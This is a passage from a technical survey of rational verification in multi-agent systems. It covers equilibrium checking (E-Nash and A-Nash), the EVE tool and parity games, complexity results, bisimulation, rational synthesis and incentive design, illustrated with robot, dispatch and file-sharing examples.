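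This supports the claim that a model without preferences misses something important, but it gives less support to Nash equilibrium as the way to add them. If bidders were waiting to keep prices down together, their profit would come from lost bids, so late bidding should have been less common when late bids always arrived. It was more common. Ariely and colleagues concluded that much of the sniping was a best response to people who raise their bids step by step, as Ann does. But when Ann loses to Bob, her own strategy is not a best response, because she would have won for $8.25 if she had entered $9 at the start. The profile is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, and a verifier who checked only equilibrium runs could miss the run that makes sniping attractive.

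Ariely and colleagues showed that nobody bids late in the Amazon version under their solution concept, a stricter relative of Nash equilibrium. After 17 auctions of practice, about one bidder in ten still bid late, even though it was unprofitable. This is a small error in a forecast of how most people will bid, but a serious one for an invariance property, because a single run can violate it.

### Agents that are faulty, malicious or mistaken

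We have reason to keep checking every run even when we know the agents' goals, because an agent may have a bug, an attacker may have taken control of it, or its owner may have given it the wrong goal. A proof that φ holds on every run covers all these cases, as long as the agent can still make only the moves in the model. Equilibrium checking doesn't cover any of them because, as Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledged in 2016, Nash equilibrium ensures nothing if several players deviate or somebody moves irrationally.

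In the dispatch centre, G ¬locked holds on every equilibrium run, but a single duplicated message can make it false. Suppose the agents take turns slowly, with agent 1 requesting the resource in rounds 0, 4, 8 and so on, and agent 2 in rounds 2, 6, 10 and so on. Both agents achieve their goals, so this is an equilibrium. Now suppose a bug makes agent 1 send its first request twice, in rounds 0 and 1. Agent 2 is idling in both rounds, so the system goes from N to A1 to L1, which violates G ¬locked, and agent 1 loses the resource forever.

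Another equilibrium, which Gutierrez and colleagues used as an example, fails differently. Agent 1 asks until it gets the resource and then idles for one round. Agent 2 asks in the rounds when agent 1 is due to idle, but if agent 1 ever asks out of turn, agent 2 asks in every round from then on. Suppose agent 1 sends one unintended request in round 1. Both agents ask in that round, so neither gets the resource. After that, agent 2 always asks because agent 1 asked out of turn, and agent 1 always asks because it is still waiting for the resource, so neither ever gets it again.

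The threat is not needed for equilibrium, since both goals are already true without it. If the agents ask in alternate rounds regardless of what happens, the same unintended request makes agent 2 lose one turn and has no further effect. The two profiles produce the same run when nothing goes wrong, so no E-Nash or A-Nash question distinguishes them.

Asking in alternate rounds also protects against much worse faults. If agent 1 asks in every even round and idles in every odd one, neither agent can ask alone in two consecutive rounds, so no behaviour of agent 2 can lead to L1 or L2. We can verify this with an ordinary model checker by fixing agent 1's strategy, leaving agent 2 unconstrained, and checking G ¬locked on all remaining runs. However, the strategy does not guarantee γ1, because agent 2 might also ask in every even round.

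Researchers in distributed computing have combined rational agents with faulty ones. BAR fault tolerance, which Aiyer and others proposed in 2005, has three kinds of participant. Byzantine participants may do anything, altruistic ones follow the protocol even when they could gain by breaking it, and rational ones break it when they would gain. In 2006 Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern built a similar idea into the definition of equilibrium. In their (k, t)-robust equilibria, no group of up to k agents can gain by deviating together, and arbitrary behaviour by up to t agents does not make the others worse off. A Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1 and t = 0.

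The dispatch centre has no equilibrium that is robust with t = 1, because agent 1 achieves its goal in every equilibrium and agent 2 could always prevent this by copying agent 1's moves. Anyone who wants protection against a faulty agent has to accept a weaker property, such as G ¬locked.

A mistake about goals can change the equilibrium verdict without any fault in the agents. Suppose agent 2's owner secretly wants some agent to lose the resource forever, so that γ2 = F locked. Agent 2 can ask in rounds 0 and 1 while agent 1 idles, which leads to L2, where agent 1 has the resource forever. Both agents achieve their goals, so this run is an equilibrium, and F locked now holds on it. The arena and the classical verdicts about it are unchanged.

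### Repairing the dispatch centre

Classical analysis therefore remains useful here, as Wooldridge and colleagues conceded. An operator who worries about duplicated requests needs to know that L1 is reachable, but this does not show that rational agents will reach it. It can also be a mistake to adopt G ¬locked as the specification and treat the failed check as a defect to repair.

The simplest repair is to delete the rule against asking twice, so that an agent that keeps asking alone keeps the resource. L1 and L2 disappear and the check succeeds. But the system now has an equilibrium in which both agents ask in every round and neither ever gets the resource. Neither agent gains by idling, because that would only give the resource to the other. This profile was not an equilibrium under the old rule, because either agent could idle for two rounds and receive the resource forever. So the repair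 makes G ¬locked true on every run, but γ1 ∧ γ2 is no longer true on every equilibrium run.

The punishment affected what rational agents did even though they never incurred it. Amazon's extension rule probably worked similarly. It took effect in only 28 of the 240 Amazon auctions that Roth and Ockenfels studied, but it gave bidders in all 240 less reason to wait until the last second.

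## Computing equilibrium runs, and when the answer says little, 2013 to 2026

The proof that rational agents never lock the dispatch centre relied on details of that system. A general method cannot test strategy profiles one by one, because there are infinitely many. In 2020 Gutierrez and colleagues described an algorithm that searches for equilibrium runs instead, and implemented it in a tool called EVE (Equilibrium Verification Environment). EVE decides E-Nash and A-Nash for any finite system whose agents have LTL goals. But for some systems its answers match those of an ordinary model checker, and for others A-Nash is true of every formula.

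### Guessing who succeeds

Only an agent whose goal is false on a run has a reason to depart from it. A run can therefore come from an equilibrium only if the other agents can respond to any departure by such an agent in a way that keeps its goal false. To decide whether φ holds on some equilibrium run, the algorithm takes these steps for every set W of agents:

1. Assume that the agents in W achieve their goals (the winners) and that the others may not (the losers).
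2. For each loser j, find the states from which the other agents together can keep γj false whatever j does. These states form j's punishment region.
3. Delete every joint move at which some loser j could get outside its punishment region by changing only its own action.
4. In what remains, look for a run from the initial state on which φ and all the winners' goals are true.

If step 4 succeeds for some W, the answer to E-Nash is "yes". The answer is still "yes" if a loser's goal also turns out to be true on the run, because that agent then has no reason to depart either.

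In step 2, the other agents commit to their next actions before j chooses. This gives j no extra advantage over the real system, where everyone acts at once. As in the proof for the dispatch centre, j is replying to a fixed deterministic strategy, so it can anticipate those actions anyway.

We can carry out the steps by hand for the loading bay with γ1 = F in1 and γ2 = F in2. Here a state has to include a record of whether each robot has been in the bay, because nobody can punish robot 1 once F in1 is true. Until then, robot 2 can keep robot 1 out by driving in whenever the bay is empty, so robot 1's punishment region consists of all states in which it has not yet got in. If robot 2 stays out of an empty bay even once, robot 1 can drive in and leave the region. When robot 1 is a loser, step 3 therefore deletes every joint move in which robot 2 stays out of an empty bay. The four choices of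 W give these results:

| Winners | Joint moves left when the bay is empty | Runs on which the winners' goals are true |
|---|---|---|
| Both robots | All | Every run on which both robots get in |
| Robot 1 | Those in which robot 1 drives in | Robot 1 gets in first and drives in again whenever it can; robot 2 never gets in |
| Robot 2 | Those in which robot 2 drives in | The same with the robots exchanged |
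| Neither | Both robots drive in | An immediate collision |

If φ is G ¬crash, the first row contains a run that satisfies φ, in which the robots take turns. If φ requires both robots to stay outside forever, no row contains such a run, so the answer to E-Nash is "no".

Once the algorithm has found a run, it can construct strategies that produce it. Every agent follows the run as long as the others do. If a loser j departs from it, the others switch permanently to keeping j's goal γj false. Each strategy has to record who departed, which a finite-state machine can do if it reads the actions of all the agents. The algorithm also misses no equilibrium run that satisfies φ. If a loser could get outside its punishment region, it would have a reply from there that made its goal true, and the profile would not be an equilibrium.

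For the dispatch centre, the algorithm gives the same result as the earlier proof. Agent 1's punishment region contains only L1, where agent 2 has the resource forever, and agent 2's punishment region contains only L2. The system starts outside both regions, so neither agent can be a loser. Step 4 can therefore succeed only when W contains both agents.

### How EVE uses parity games

EVE first converts each goal into a deterministic automaton that reads the run and records what the goal requires. The automaton for F in1 has two states, "not yet" and "done". Each state has a numerical priority, and the goal is true if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For F in1, "not yet" has priority 1 and "done" has priority 0. EVE then runs the system and all the automata side by side and treats each combination of their states as a single state. Gutierrez and colleagues proved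 that this larger game has the same equilibria as the original.

Whether a run satisfies a condition of this kind does not depend on any finite beginning of the run. Agents who want to punish j can therefore ignore what happened before j deviated, except for what the current state records.

To find j's punishment region, EVE solves a parity game, a two-player game on a graph in which the winner depends on whether the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even or odd. In each state, the first player chooses actions for all the agents except j, and then the second player chooses an action for j. EVE adds 1 to each of j's priorities, which swaps even and odd, so the first player wins exactly when γj is false. From every state of a parity game, one of the players has a winning strategy that depends only on the current state. Nobody knows whether parity games can be solved in polynomial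 time, but the best known algorithms come close to polynomial time.

In step 4, EVE combines the winners' conditions into a list of requirements of the form "if the run visits E infinitely often, it also visits C infinitely often", where E and C are sets of states. An automaton with such a list is a Streett automaton, and an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether some run meets all the requirements. EVE translates the formula φ into a separate automaton. For A-Nash, EVE searches for an equilibrium run that satisfies ¬φ and answers yes only if there is none. If it finds one, the strategies that produce it are a counterexample.

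One of the case studies for EVE concerns servers that hold copies of the same data. A server is always either serving clients or "gossiping", which means exchanging updates with other servers. A serving server can start gossiping at any time. It then waits until another server is gossiping too, and both go back to serving. Each server's goal is to gossip infinitely often. EVE confirmed that on every equilibrium run, at least one server serves clients infinitely often.

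However, with at least two servers, both properties hold on every run. Whenever two servers gossip at once, they return to serving at the next step, and at all other times at least one is already serving. An ordinary model checker would have given the same answers. The goals do affect another property, that every server gossips infinitely often. This is false on the run where they all serve forever, but true on every equilibrium run, because a server can achieve its goal alone by starting to gossip whenever it is serving.

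In a second example, two robots must cross a grid to opposite corners, moving at every step. The designer wants equilibrium strategies that take both robots to their corners without a crash. On one grid this is impossible, because one robot has no safe place to move back and forth while the other passes. With the obstacles arranged differently, both robots have such a place and suitable strategies exist. This is an E-Nash problem in which φ is the condition that the robots never crash and both reach their corners, and a "yes" comes with strategies that the designer can use.

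### What the questions cost

Checking whether a given profile is an equilibrium is comparatively easy. If we fix the strategies of all agents except one, only that agent still has choices, and an LTL model checker can check whether some run satisfies its goal. In iterated Boolean games, where agents set Boolean variables in every round, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like LTL model checking.

E-Nash, A-Nash and deciding whether any equilibrium exists are all 2EXPTIME-complete in these games. Wooldridge and colleagues attributed the increase to the need to check for winning strategies, as in LTL synthesis, and added that even very simple goals do not remove it. In the algorithm above, the agents who punish j need a winning strategy.

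The algorithm for EVE runs in time polynomial in the number of states of the system, exponential in the number of agents and doubly exponential in the length of the goals, which is the best possible bound of this kind. The double exponential comes from the worst-case size of the automata, but an automaton such as the one for F in1 is tiny.

Restricting the goals can lower the complexity. Suppose that every goal in an iterated Boolean game has the form G ψ, where ψ contains no temporal operators. Then agent j's goal fails as soon as ψ is false in a single round. If the other agents can choose values that make ψ false whatever j does, they can punish j in the round after any deviation. If they can't, j always has a reply that keeps ψ true, so j cannot be a loser in equilibrium. We can therefore identify the possible losers without solving any parity games. We then only need to look for a run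 that satisfies φ and the winners' goals, and E-Nash becomes PSPACE-complete.

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, studied two other kinds of goal, on systems given as explicit graphs. The first kind uses a fragment of LTL called GR(1), whose formulas have the form

(G F ψ1 ∧ … ∧ G F ψm) → (G F χ1 ∧ … ∧ G F χn),

where the ψs and χs contain no temporal operators. Such a formula means that if every ψ is true infinitely often, so is every χ. The goals in the dispatch centre have this form, with a left-hand side that is always true.

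The second kind is numerical. Each state gives the agent a reward, and the agent wants the highest possible long-run average, called its mean payoff. For example, if robot 1 earns 1 whenever it is in the bay and 0 otherwise, it gets a mean payoff of 1/4 when the robots take turns, because it is in the bay in one state out of four. The costs of E-Nash are:

| Agents' goals | Form of φ | Cost of E-Nash |
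|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed |
| Mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

With GR(1) goals and an LTL formula φ, equilibrium checking is thus in the same complexity class as ordinary LTL model checking.

### When every run is an equilibrium run

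The file-sharing game has simple goals, γ1 = G F (d1 ∧ u2) and γ2 = G F (d2 ∧ u1), but equilibrium checking reveals nothing about it because every run is the result of some equilibrium. This includes the run on which both agents upload forever and neither receives a file. In the equilibrium for a given run, each agent follows the run for as long as the other does, and downloads on every tick after the other departs from it.

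An agent that departs from the profile may download a file on that tick, while the other is still uploading, but the other agent never uploads again. The departing agent therefore downloads successfully only finitely often and does not achieve its goal. Neither agent can gain by departing, so the profile is an equilibrium.

The same argument works for every run that the strategies can produce. If strategies are finite-state machines, these are the runs that eventually repeat the same block of ticks forever. This restriction does not affect the answers, because if any run of a finite system satisfies an LTL formula, an eventually periodic one does too. The answer to E-Nash is therefore yes exactly when some run satisfies φ, and the answer to A-Nash is yes exactly when every run does. In the algorithm, both punishment regions contain every state, so step 3 deletes nothing.

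This explains why the table of file-sharing strategies contained exceptions to Wooldridge and colleagues' remark that in every equilibrium either both agents succeed or neither does. A simpler exception is the profile in which agent 1 always uploads and agent 2 always downloads. Agent 2 achieves its goal, but agent 1 does not and cannot gain by changing strategy, because agent 2 never uploads. The paper states the goals in CTL, as AG AF (di ∧ u1−i) for agents numbered 0 and 1, but the exception remains because deterministic strategies produce a single run, on which the CTL and LTL versions of the goals are equivalent.

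Game theorists call similar results folk theorems. Roughly, players who meet repeatedly and can punish each other can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as they would get under the harshest punishment the others could impose. In the file-sharing game, each agent can make the other fail, so no outcome is worse for either agent than the punishment.

A small change to the goals can determine whether this happens. In the loading bay with goals F in1 and F in2, the run on which both robots stay outside forever is not an equilibrium run, because either robot could achieve its goal by driving in once. Suppose the companies instead want their robots to get in infinitely often. A robot then gains nothing by driving in once if the other responds by driving in whenever the bay is empty. With these goals, every eventually periodic run is an equilibrium run, including the one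 on which neither robot moves.

A stricter solution concept may exclude some of these runs. A strong Nash equilibrium requires that no group of agents can all gain by switching strategies together. This rules out the file-sharing runs on which neither agent succeeds, since both would gain by agreeing to take turns, but not the run on which agent 1 uploads forever for agent 2's benefit, because agent 2 cannot gain from a change.

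### When there is no equilibrium

The opposite problem occurs in matching pennies. Agent 1 controls the variable p, agent 2 controls q, and their goals are

γ1 = p ↔ q

γ2 = ¬(p ↔ q).

The goals contain no temporal operators, so only the first round matters. Agent 1 wants the two values to match and agent 2 wants them to differ. Whatever values they choose, one agent's goal is false, and that agent could make it true by switching its own variable's value. The game therefore has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies.

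Since NE(M) is empty, the answer to A-Nash is "yes" for G p, for ¬G p and even for the contradiction p ∧ ¬p. Ordinary model checking does not have this problem, because every state has a successor and so every system has at least one run. Gutierrez and colleagues pointed out that when EVE finds no equilibrium run for ¬φ, either all equilibria satisfy φ or there are none. A user can distinguish the two cases by solving E-Nash for the formula "true", since the answer is "yes" exactly when an equilibrium exists.

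Matching pennies is also a counterexample to a proof in the 2021 survey of rational verification. The proof is meant to show that A-Nash is at least as hard as LTL synthesis, the problem of finding a strategy for a system that ensures φ whatever its environment does. It gives the system the goal φ and the environment the goal ¬φ, and relies on the claim that the system has a winning strategy if and only if φ holds on all equilibrium runs. Let φ be p ↔ q, where the system controls p and the environment controls q. The system has no winning strategy, because the environment can choose the opposite value. But φ holds on all equilibrium runs, because there are none. The claim is true when the two players move in turn, since one of them has a winning strategy and an equilibrium always exists.

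The survey's conclusion about complexity still holds, and we can repair the proof by using E-Nash. If the system has a winning strategy, any profile that contains it is an equilibrium on which φ is true, because the system's goal is already met and the environment cannot prevent it. Conversely, if φ is true on some equilibrium run, no change in the environment's strategy makes φ false, so the system's strategy is winning. The answer to E-Nash for φ is therefore "yes" exactly when the system can win. A-Nash for ¬φ always has the opposite answer, and reversing an answer takes no extra time, so both problems are at least as hard as synthesis.

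Agents could also choose at random. Matching pennies then has an equilibrium where each agent picks "true" with probability 1/2. But such a profile can produce different runs, so φ may be true only with some probability, and E-Nash and A-Nash would need new definitions. Random choice can also make the computation impossible. According to Brice, no algorithm can decide whether a stochastic game has an equilibrium with payoffs in given ranges if players may randomise and want to maximise their expected payoffs.

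### The temptation of chaos

Brice checks a strategy for one player, the Leader, by testing whether the Leader's payoff exceeds a threshold t whenever the other players respond rationally. He found that equilibria can fail to exist even when agents move one at a time and so don't have to guess each other's next move. This can happen when players have mean payoffs and "rationally" means subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those the players never intended.

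His example is a game with four states, a, b, c and d, that has no subgame-perfect equilibrium with certain payoffs. In state a, player 1 either moves to c, where the game stays forever, or passes the turn to player 2 in state b. Player 2 either moves to d, where the game stays forever, or passes the turn back.

| What happens | Player 1's mean payoff | Player 2's mean payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The game ends up in c | 1 | 1 |
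| The game ends up in d | 2 | 2 |
| The players pass forever | 0 | 3 |

If player 1 plans to pass forever, player 2 does best to pass forever too, which leaves player 1 with 0. Player 1 would rather move to c, so this is not an equilibrium. Player 1 must therefore plan to move to c at some point. But player 2 would then move to d just before that, to get 2 instead of 1.

If player 1 passes at the planned point instead, then by the same reasoning player 1 must have a plan to move to c at some later point, and player 2 will move to d before then. Passing therefore gives player 1 a payoff of 2, while moving to c gives only 1. Player 1 should not carry out the original plan, and the same is true of any other plan to stop.

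Brice's example also has a Leader, who has no choices and always receives 0. Under the definition, it is still true that the Leader gets more than 1 whenever the others respond rationally, because they have no rational response. Brice calls this the temptation of chaos. A designer could pass the check with a strategy that leaves the other players no rational response, however badly the system then performs.

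Brice repairs the check by considering the responses that are as rational as possible. In an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies after any history. He proved that every mean-payoff game has a smallest ε for which such an equilibrium exists, and the repaired check uses that ε, which is 1 in his example. With the payoffs in the table, player 1 can always plan to move to c and player 2 to d. Player 1 could then gain 1 by passing, and player 2 could gain nothing. The Leader's payoff is still 0, so the repaired check gives the correct answer, that the Leader does not get more than 1.

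The repaired problem is P^NP-complete, meaning that an algorithm with immediate answers to questions in NP could solve it in polynomial time, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable this way. The original problem is coNP-complete, which is probably easier. The extra work comes from finding the smallest ε, which Brice showed can be written in polynomial space.

Among the settings Brice studied, only subgame-perfect equilibrium in mean-payoff games needs the repair, because the others always have equilibria. The repair would not help much with matching pennies. If an achieved goal is worth 1 and a failed one 0, an agent who gains by switching always gains exactly 1. When there is no equilibrium, the smallest ε is therefore 1, and every profile is an ε-equilibrium. Checking φ against every response that is "as rational as possible" then means checking it on every run.

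### Equivalent systems with different equilibria

Even when equilibria exist, they may depend on details of the model that do not affect classical verification, so bisimilar graphs can have different equilibria although they satisfy the same LTL and CTL formulas.

Suppose two robots stand at a gate operated by a third agent, the gatekeeper. On the first tick, each robot either waits or pushes. If both wait, the gate locks and neither robot ever gets in. If at least one pushes, the gatekeeper has to let exactly one robot in, and the other stays outside forever. The robots' goals are γ1 = F in1 and γ2 = F in2, and the gatekeeper's goal is γ3 = G ¬(in1 ∨ in2).

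One model of this has separate states for "robot 1 pushed" and "only robot 2 pushed", and another has a single state for "somebody pushed". All three states satisfy the same propositions, and the same actions lead from each to the same results, so the two models are bisimilar.

E-Nash for G ¬(in1 ∨ in2) holds if there is an equilibrium in which neither robot gets in. The gatekeeper would have to deter each robot from pushing by threatening to let the other one in. If the gatekeeper's strategy can depend only on the states visited so far, it can do this in the first model but not in the second. In the second it has to choose the same robot whoever pushed, and that robot would gain by pushing. E-Nash is therefore true of the first model and false of the second.

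The answer changes with the information that strategies can use:

| What a strategy can depend on | Separate states | Single state |
|---|---|---|
| All agents' actions so far | yes | yes |
| The states visited so far | yes | no |
| The propositions true so far | no | no |

*Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* proves that any two bisimilar systems have the same strategies of the first and third kinds, and that these strategies produce the same actions in both systems. The systems therefore have the same equilibria in these strategies. This is not true of strategies that depend on states, the usual kind in computer science. In the paper's own pair of bisimilar games, the three agents' goals have the same form as those at the gate, but one game has no equilibrium in state-based strategies. The second model of the gate does have other equilibria, such as one in which robot 1 pushes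 and the gatekeeper lets it in.

State-based strategies do not cause this problem in certain two-agent games or in iterated Boolean games, where each state shows what every agent has just done. Replacing Nash equilibrium with strong or subgame-perfect equilibrium does not solve the problem in general.

EVE uses strategies that take all the agents' actions as input, so a user can replace the graph with a smaller bisimilar one before looking for equilibria. Gutierrez and colleagues compared it with PRALINE and MCMAS, which do not use such strategies. On the pair of bisimilar games from the earlier paper, only EVE found an equilibrium in both.

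But EVE's answer is correct for a real system only if the agents can see each other's actions. A gatekeeper that knows somebody pushed, but not who, cannot carry out its threat. Modelling such a gatekeeper requires a game with imperfect information, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a game has an equilibrium when there are more than two agents.

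## Who still chooses the standard, 2010 to 2026

Before a tool can solve E-Nash or A-Nash for the dispatch centre, somebody has to choose the formula φ to check. This person need not own either agent. Rational verification may therefore seem to have kept the privileged specifier, because φ still comes from outside the system.

The wording of Wooldridge and colleagues suggests a reply. In the classical case, they describe φ as the behaviour the designer finds acceptable, but in equilibrium checking it only represents "a property of interest". φ is then a question about the system and no longer the standard for judging its agents. If the answer to A-Nash for some safety property is "no", we learn what rational agents might do, but no agent has made a mistake. People can also ask about incompatible formulas without having to agree on one. In the loading bay, company 1 can ask whether its robot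 always gets in first, company 2 can ask the same about its own, and both get the answer "no".

This reply works only if the person asking cannot redesign the system. Someone who can will be able to keep changing it until they get the answer they want, so φ determines which system gets built, as in the classical case. Wooldridge and colleagues themselves discuss ways to manage games with "socially undesirable equilibria". Somebody has to decide which equilibria are undesirable, and a formula that expresses this decision is a standard for the whole system.

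### Designing a system for rational agents

*Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009; conference version 2010) replaced the hostile environment of classical synthesis with rational agents. The input is a formula φ for the system and a goal for each agent in its environment. The output is a program for the system and a suggested strategy for each agent. If every agent follows its suggested strategy, φ is true and no agent can gain by departing alone.

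φ is again a standard of correctness, and it belongs to one party. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes the method as centred on a special system process. The agents' goals limit what the designer can suggest, but the designer does not have to make them true.

In the file-sharing game that Wooldridge and colleagues based on an example by Fisman and colleagues, a valid solution may give the other agents very little. Suppose we design agent 1, and φ is its goal γ1 = G F (d1 ∧ u2). In one valid solution, agent 1 downloads on every tick and we suggest that agent 2 upload on every tick. Since agent 1 never uploads, agent 2 does equally well whether or not it follows the suggestion. If agent 2 also downloads on every tick, φ is false.

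Later researchers therefore distinguish two versions of the problem. In the cooperative version, as *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) explains, the designer can tell the other agents how to behave as long as the suggestions form an equilibrium. In the non-cooperative version, the other agents may behave in any way that forms an equilibrium. Brice credits the non-cooperative version to Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2016).

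To write the two versions as formulas, let σ0 be the system's strategy and let r consist of one strategy for each of the other agents. Call r a rational response to σ0 if none of these agents could gain by switching alone while the system keeps to σ0. The questions are then

∃σ0 ∃ rational r : ρ(σ0, r) ⊨ φ (cooperative)

∃σ0 ∀ rational r : ρ(σ0, r) ⊨ φ (non-cooperative).

*The Complexity of Concurrent Rational Synthesis* (2017) labels the two questions optimistic and pessimistic. If the designer controls no component, there is no σ0, and the questions become E-Nash and A-Nash. The quantifier ∃σ0 therefore represents the designer's power to change the system.

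In the file-sharing game, agent 1 needs a different strategy to pass the non-cooperative test. It can download on the first tick, then upload exactly when agent 2 uploaded on the tick before. Agent 2 can now receive files, but only on a tick right after one of its own uploads. To receive infinitely many, it has to alternate between uploading and downloading infinitely often. Each time it switches from downloading to uploading, agent 1 is downloading and receives a file. Every rational response therefore makes γ1 true, even though the designer no longer gives agent 2 any instructions.

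This solution depends on knowing what agent 2 wants. According to *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, methods of this kind assume that the goals and rationality of all components are common knowledge. If agent 2 in fact wants only one file, it can upload once, download once and never upload again. Agent 1 then receives a single file and φ is false.

### Taxing the agents

A person who cannot reprogram any of a system's components may still be able to change what their actions cost. *Incentive Engineering for Boolean Games* (Wooldridge, Endriss, Kraus and Lang, 2013) studies this possibility in Boolean games, which are like iterated Boolean games with only one round. An outside authority taxes each action, and each agent wants first to achieve its goal and then to pay as little as possible.

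One round of the file-sharing game can serve as an example. Each agent either uploads or downloads, and it achieves its goal if it downloads while the other uploads. The table shows which outcomes are equilibria:

| Outcome | No tax | Tax on downloading | Tax on uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both upload, and nobody receives a file | no | no | no |
| One uploads, and the other receives a file | yes | yes | no |
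| Both download, and nobody receives a file | yes | no | yes |

When both agents download, neither can achieve its goal by switching. A tax on downloading therefore makes each prefer to upload, so downloading by both is no longer an equilibrium. A tax on uploading has the opposite effect, because an agent gains nothing by uploading and switches to downloading to avoid the tax.

Let φ be the property that somebody receives a file. Without taxes, φ holds in some equilibria but not in all. The first tax makes it hold in every equilibrium, and the second makes it hold in none. The agents' goals never change, so whether anybody receives a file depends on what the authority prefers. However, no tax can produce an equilibrium in which both agents upload, because an agent whose partner uploads will pay any tax to get the file.

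Wooldridge and colleagues also mention a model in which agents act on their beliefs about the environment, and a central authority influences them by revealing selected facts to change those beliefs. In *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, Parker (2023) reports that model checking of a protocol for managing energy use revealed weaknesses that arise when some participants behave selfishly, and that a simple incentive scheme reduced the problem.

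### One specifier on purpose

Some researchers still deliberately let one party decide what counts as correct. They check a single system, usually with a single owner, and use the other agents' goals only to predict how those agents will respond to it. A self-driving car is a typical example.

In *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games*, the system is the Leader, and the designer supplies its strategy. With that strategy fixed, the other players respond rationally if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium or a subgame-perfect equilibrium, depending on the definition chosen.

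*Pareto-Rational Verification* (Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines, 2022) treats the whole environment as one agent with several objectives. A run that the system's strategy allows is rational if it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other allowed run achieves all the same objectives and at least one more. In the paper's example, the system is a self-driving car that has to cross a junction without an accident, and the environment consists of two other cars and the traffic light controller. The environment's objectives include turning each light green at some point and letting several cars cross at once.

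This definition lowers the complexity of checking. With LTL objectives, Pareto-rational verification of a fixed strategy is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary LTL model checking, whereas A-Nash is 2EXPTIME-complete. Once the designer has fixed the system's strategy, only one agent has choices left, so the algorithm need not work out who could punish whom. If the design leaves some of the system's moves open and the check has to cover every way of filling them in, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, like A-Nash.

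The weakness is that two drivers and a traffic controller may not act as one agent. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2024), in *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*, compare both definitions in games where each party wants to reach one of its targets at the lowest cost, and give an example in which they lead to opposite verdicts. A token starts at v0, and every move costs 1. The players move it as follows:

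- At v0, agent 1 sends it to v1 or v2.
- At v1, the system sends it to v2 or v3.
- At v2, agent 2 sends it to v4 or v5, and makes the same choice whichever way the token arrived.

The token stays at v3, v4 or v5 once it arrives there. The system's targets are v3 and v4, agent 1's are v3 and v5, and agent 2's are v1 and v4. A party that never reaches a target has infinite cost. If the system's strategy is to send the token from v1 to v2, four runs are possible:

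| Run | System's cost | Agent 1's cost | Agent 2's cost | Nash equilibrium? | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0, v2, v5 | ∞ | 2 | ∞ | no | yes |
| v0, v1, v2, v5 | ∞ | 3 | 1 | no | yes |
| v0, v1, v2, v4 | 3 | ∞ | 1 | yes | no |
| v0, v2, v4 | 2 | ∞ | 2 | yes | no |

Suppose the system has to reach a target at a cost of at most 3. If the agents act separately, it does so on every rational run, but if they act as one, it does so on none. The second run shows why. It is better for the pair than either of the last two, because agent 1 reaches a target and agent 2's cost is no higher. But it is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 could reduce its cost by 1 by going straight to v2. This gain depends on the rule that agent 2 ignores the token's route. If agent 2 could choose v4 when the token comes straight from v0 and v5 when it comes through v1, agent 1 would do worse by taking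 the shortcut. The second run would then be an equilibrium, and the system would fail under both definitions.

A designer who doesn't know which definition fits can send the token from v1 to v3 instead. The only rational run is then v0, v1, v3 under both definitions, and the system's cost is 2.

Finding such a strategy is much harder than checking one. When costs in these games are never negative, checking a given strategy against all Nash responses is coNP-complete. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin could not determine whether any algorithm solves the corresponding synthesis problem when the environment has two or more agents. No algorithm solves it if costs can be negative.

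### A one-sided question about a larger game

Checking one system against rational responses looks different from asking what happens in all equilibria, where no agent has a special status. Brice showed that each problem can be turned into the other. To turn the first into the second, he builds a product game from the original game and a finite-state machine that represents Leader's strategy:

1. Each state of the product combines a state of the original game with an internal state of the machine.
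2. Wherever Leader would have a choice, the product keeps only the moves that the machine allows.
3. If the machine allows several moves, a new player called Demon picks one. Demon's payoff is always 0, so every choice is rational for Demon, and the check covers every strategy that fits the design.

Leader has no choices in the product but keeps the same payoff. Brice proved that Leader's payoff exceeds a given threshold under every rational response in the original game if and only if it exceeds that threshold in every equilibrium of the product.

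His players move one at a time, but with a fixed deterministic strategy the same idea works for the loading bay. Let robot 1 be Leader, with φ = F in1 ∧ G ¬crash, and let its strategy be "early". The machine has two internal states, "go" and "done", and the product has these states:

| State | If robot 2 stays out | If robot 2 enters |
|---|---|---|
| Bay empty, go | Robot 1 in the bay, done | Collision, done |
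| Robot 1 in the bay, done | Bay empty, done | (no choice) |
| Bay empty, done | Bay empty, done | Robot 2 in the bay, done |
| Robot 2 in the bay, done | Bay empty, done | (no choice) |
| Collision, done | Collision, done | (no choice) |

Only robot 2 has choices, and its goal is F in2. To achieve it, robot 2 must stay out on the first tick and enter later. On every run where it does, robot 1 enters first and there is no collision, so φ is true and the strategy passes. Against a hostile robot 2, no strategy for robot 1 guarantees φ.

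Robot 1 could not pass the check by driving in whenever the bay is empty, because robot 2 would then have no way to get in, and even a collision would count as a rational response. A loophole remains in some games with numerical payoffs. A Leader with unlimited memory can give another player a higher payoff the longer that player delays a move, so no best response exists and the check succeeds by default.

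The check also assumes that robot 1 commits to its strategy first and robot 2 responds. Company 2 can run the same check with the roles swapped, and its "early" strategy will pass. Both results are correct, but the robots cannot both be Leader in the same system, so if both companies install their verified strategies, the robots collide on the first tick.

The translation in the other direction is simpler. To check whether φ holds in all equilibria of a game, we can add a Leader with no moves and the goal φ. The Leader's only strategy is to do nothing, and that strategy passes exactly when φ holds in all equilibria. Both translations take polynomial time for the classes of games that Brice considered.

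We therefore cannot tell from the mathematics whether φ is a standard or a question. Anyone who asks an A-Nash question is in the position of a Leader without moves. The objection is correct that such a person is always present, but they gain authority over the agents only by controlling a component, a tax or some other part of the game.

### The definition of rationality is also a standard

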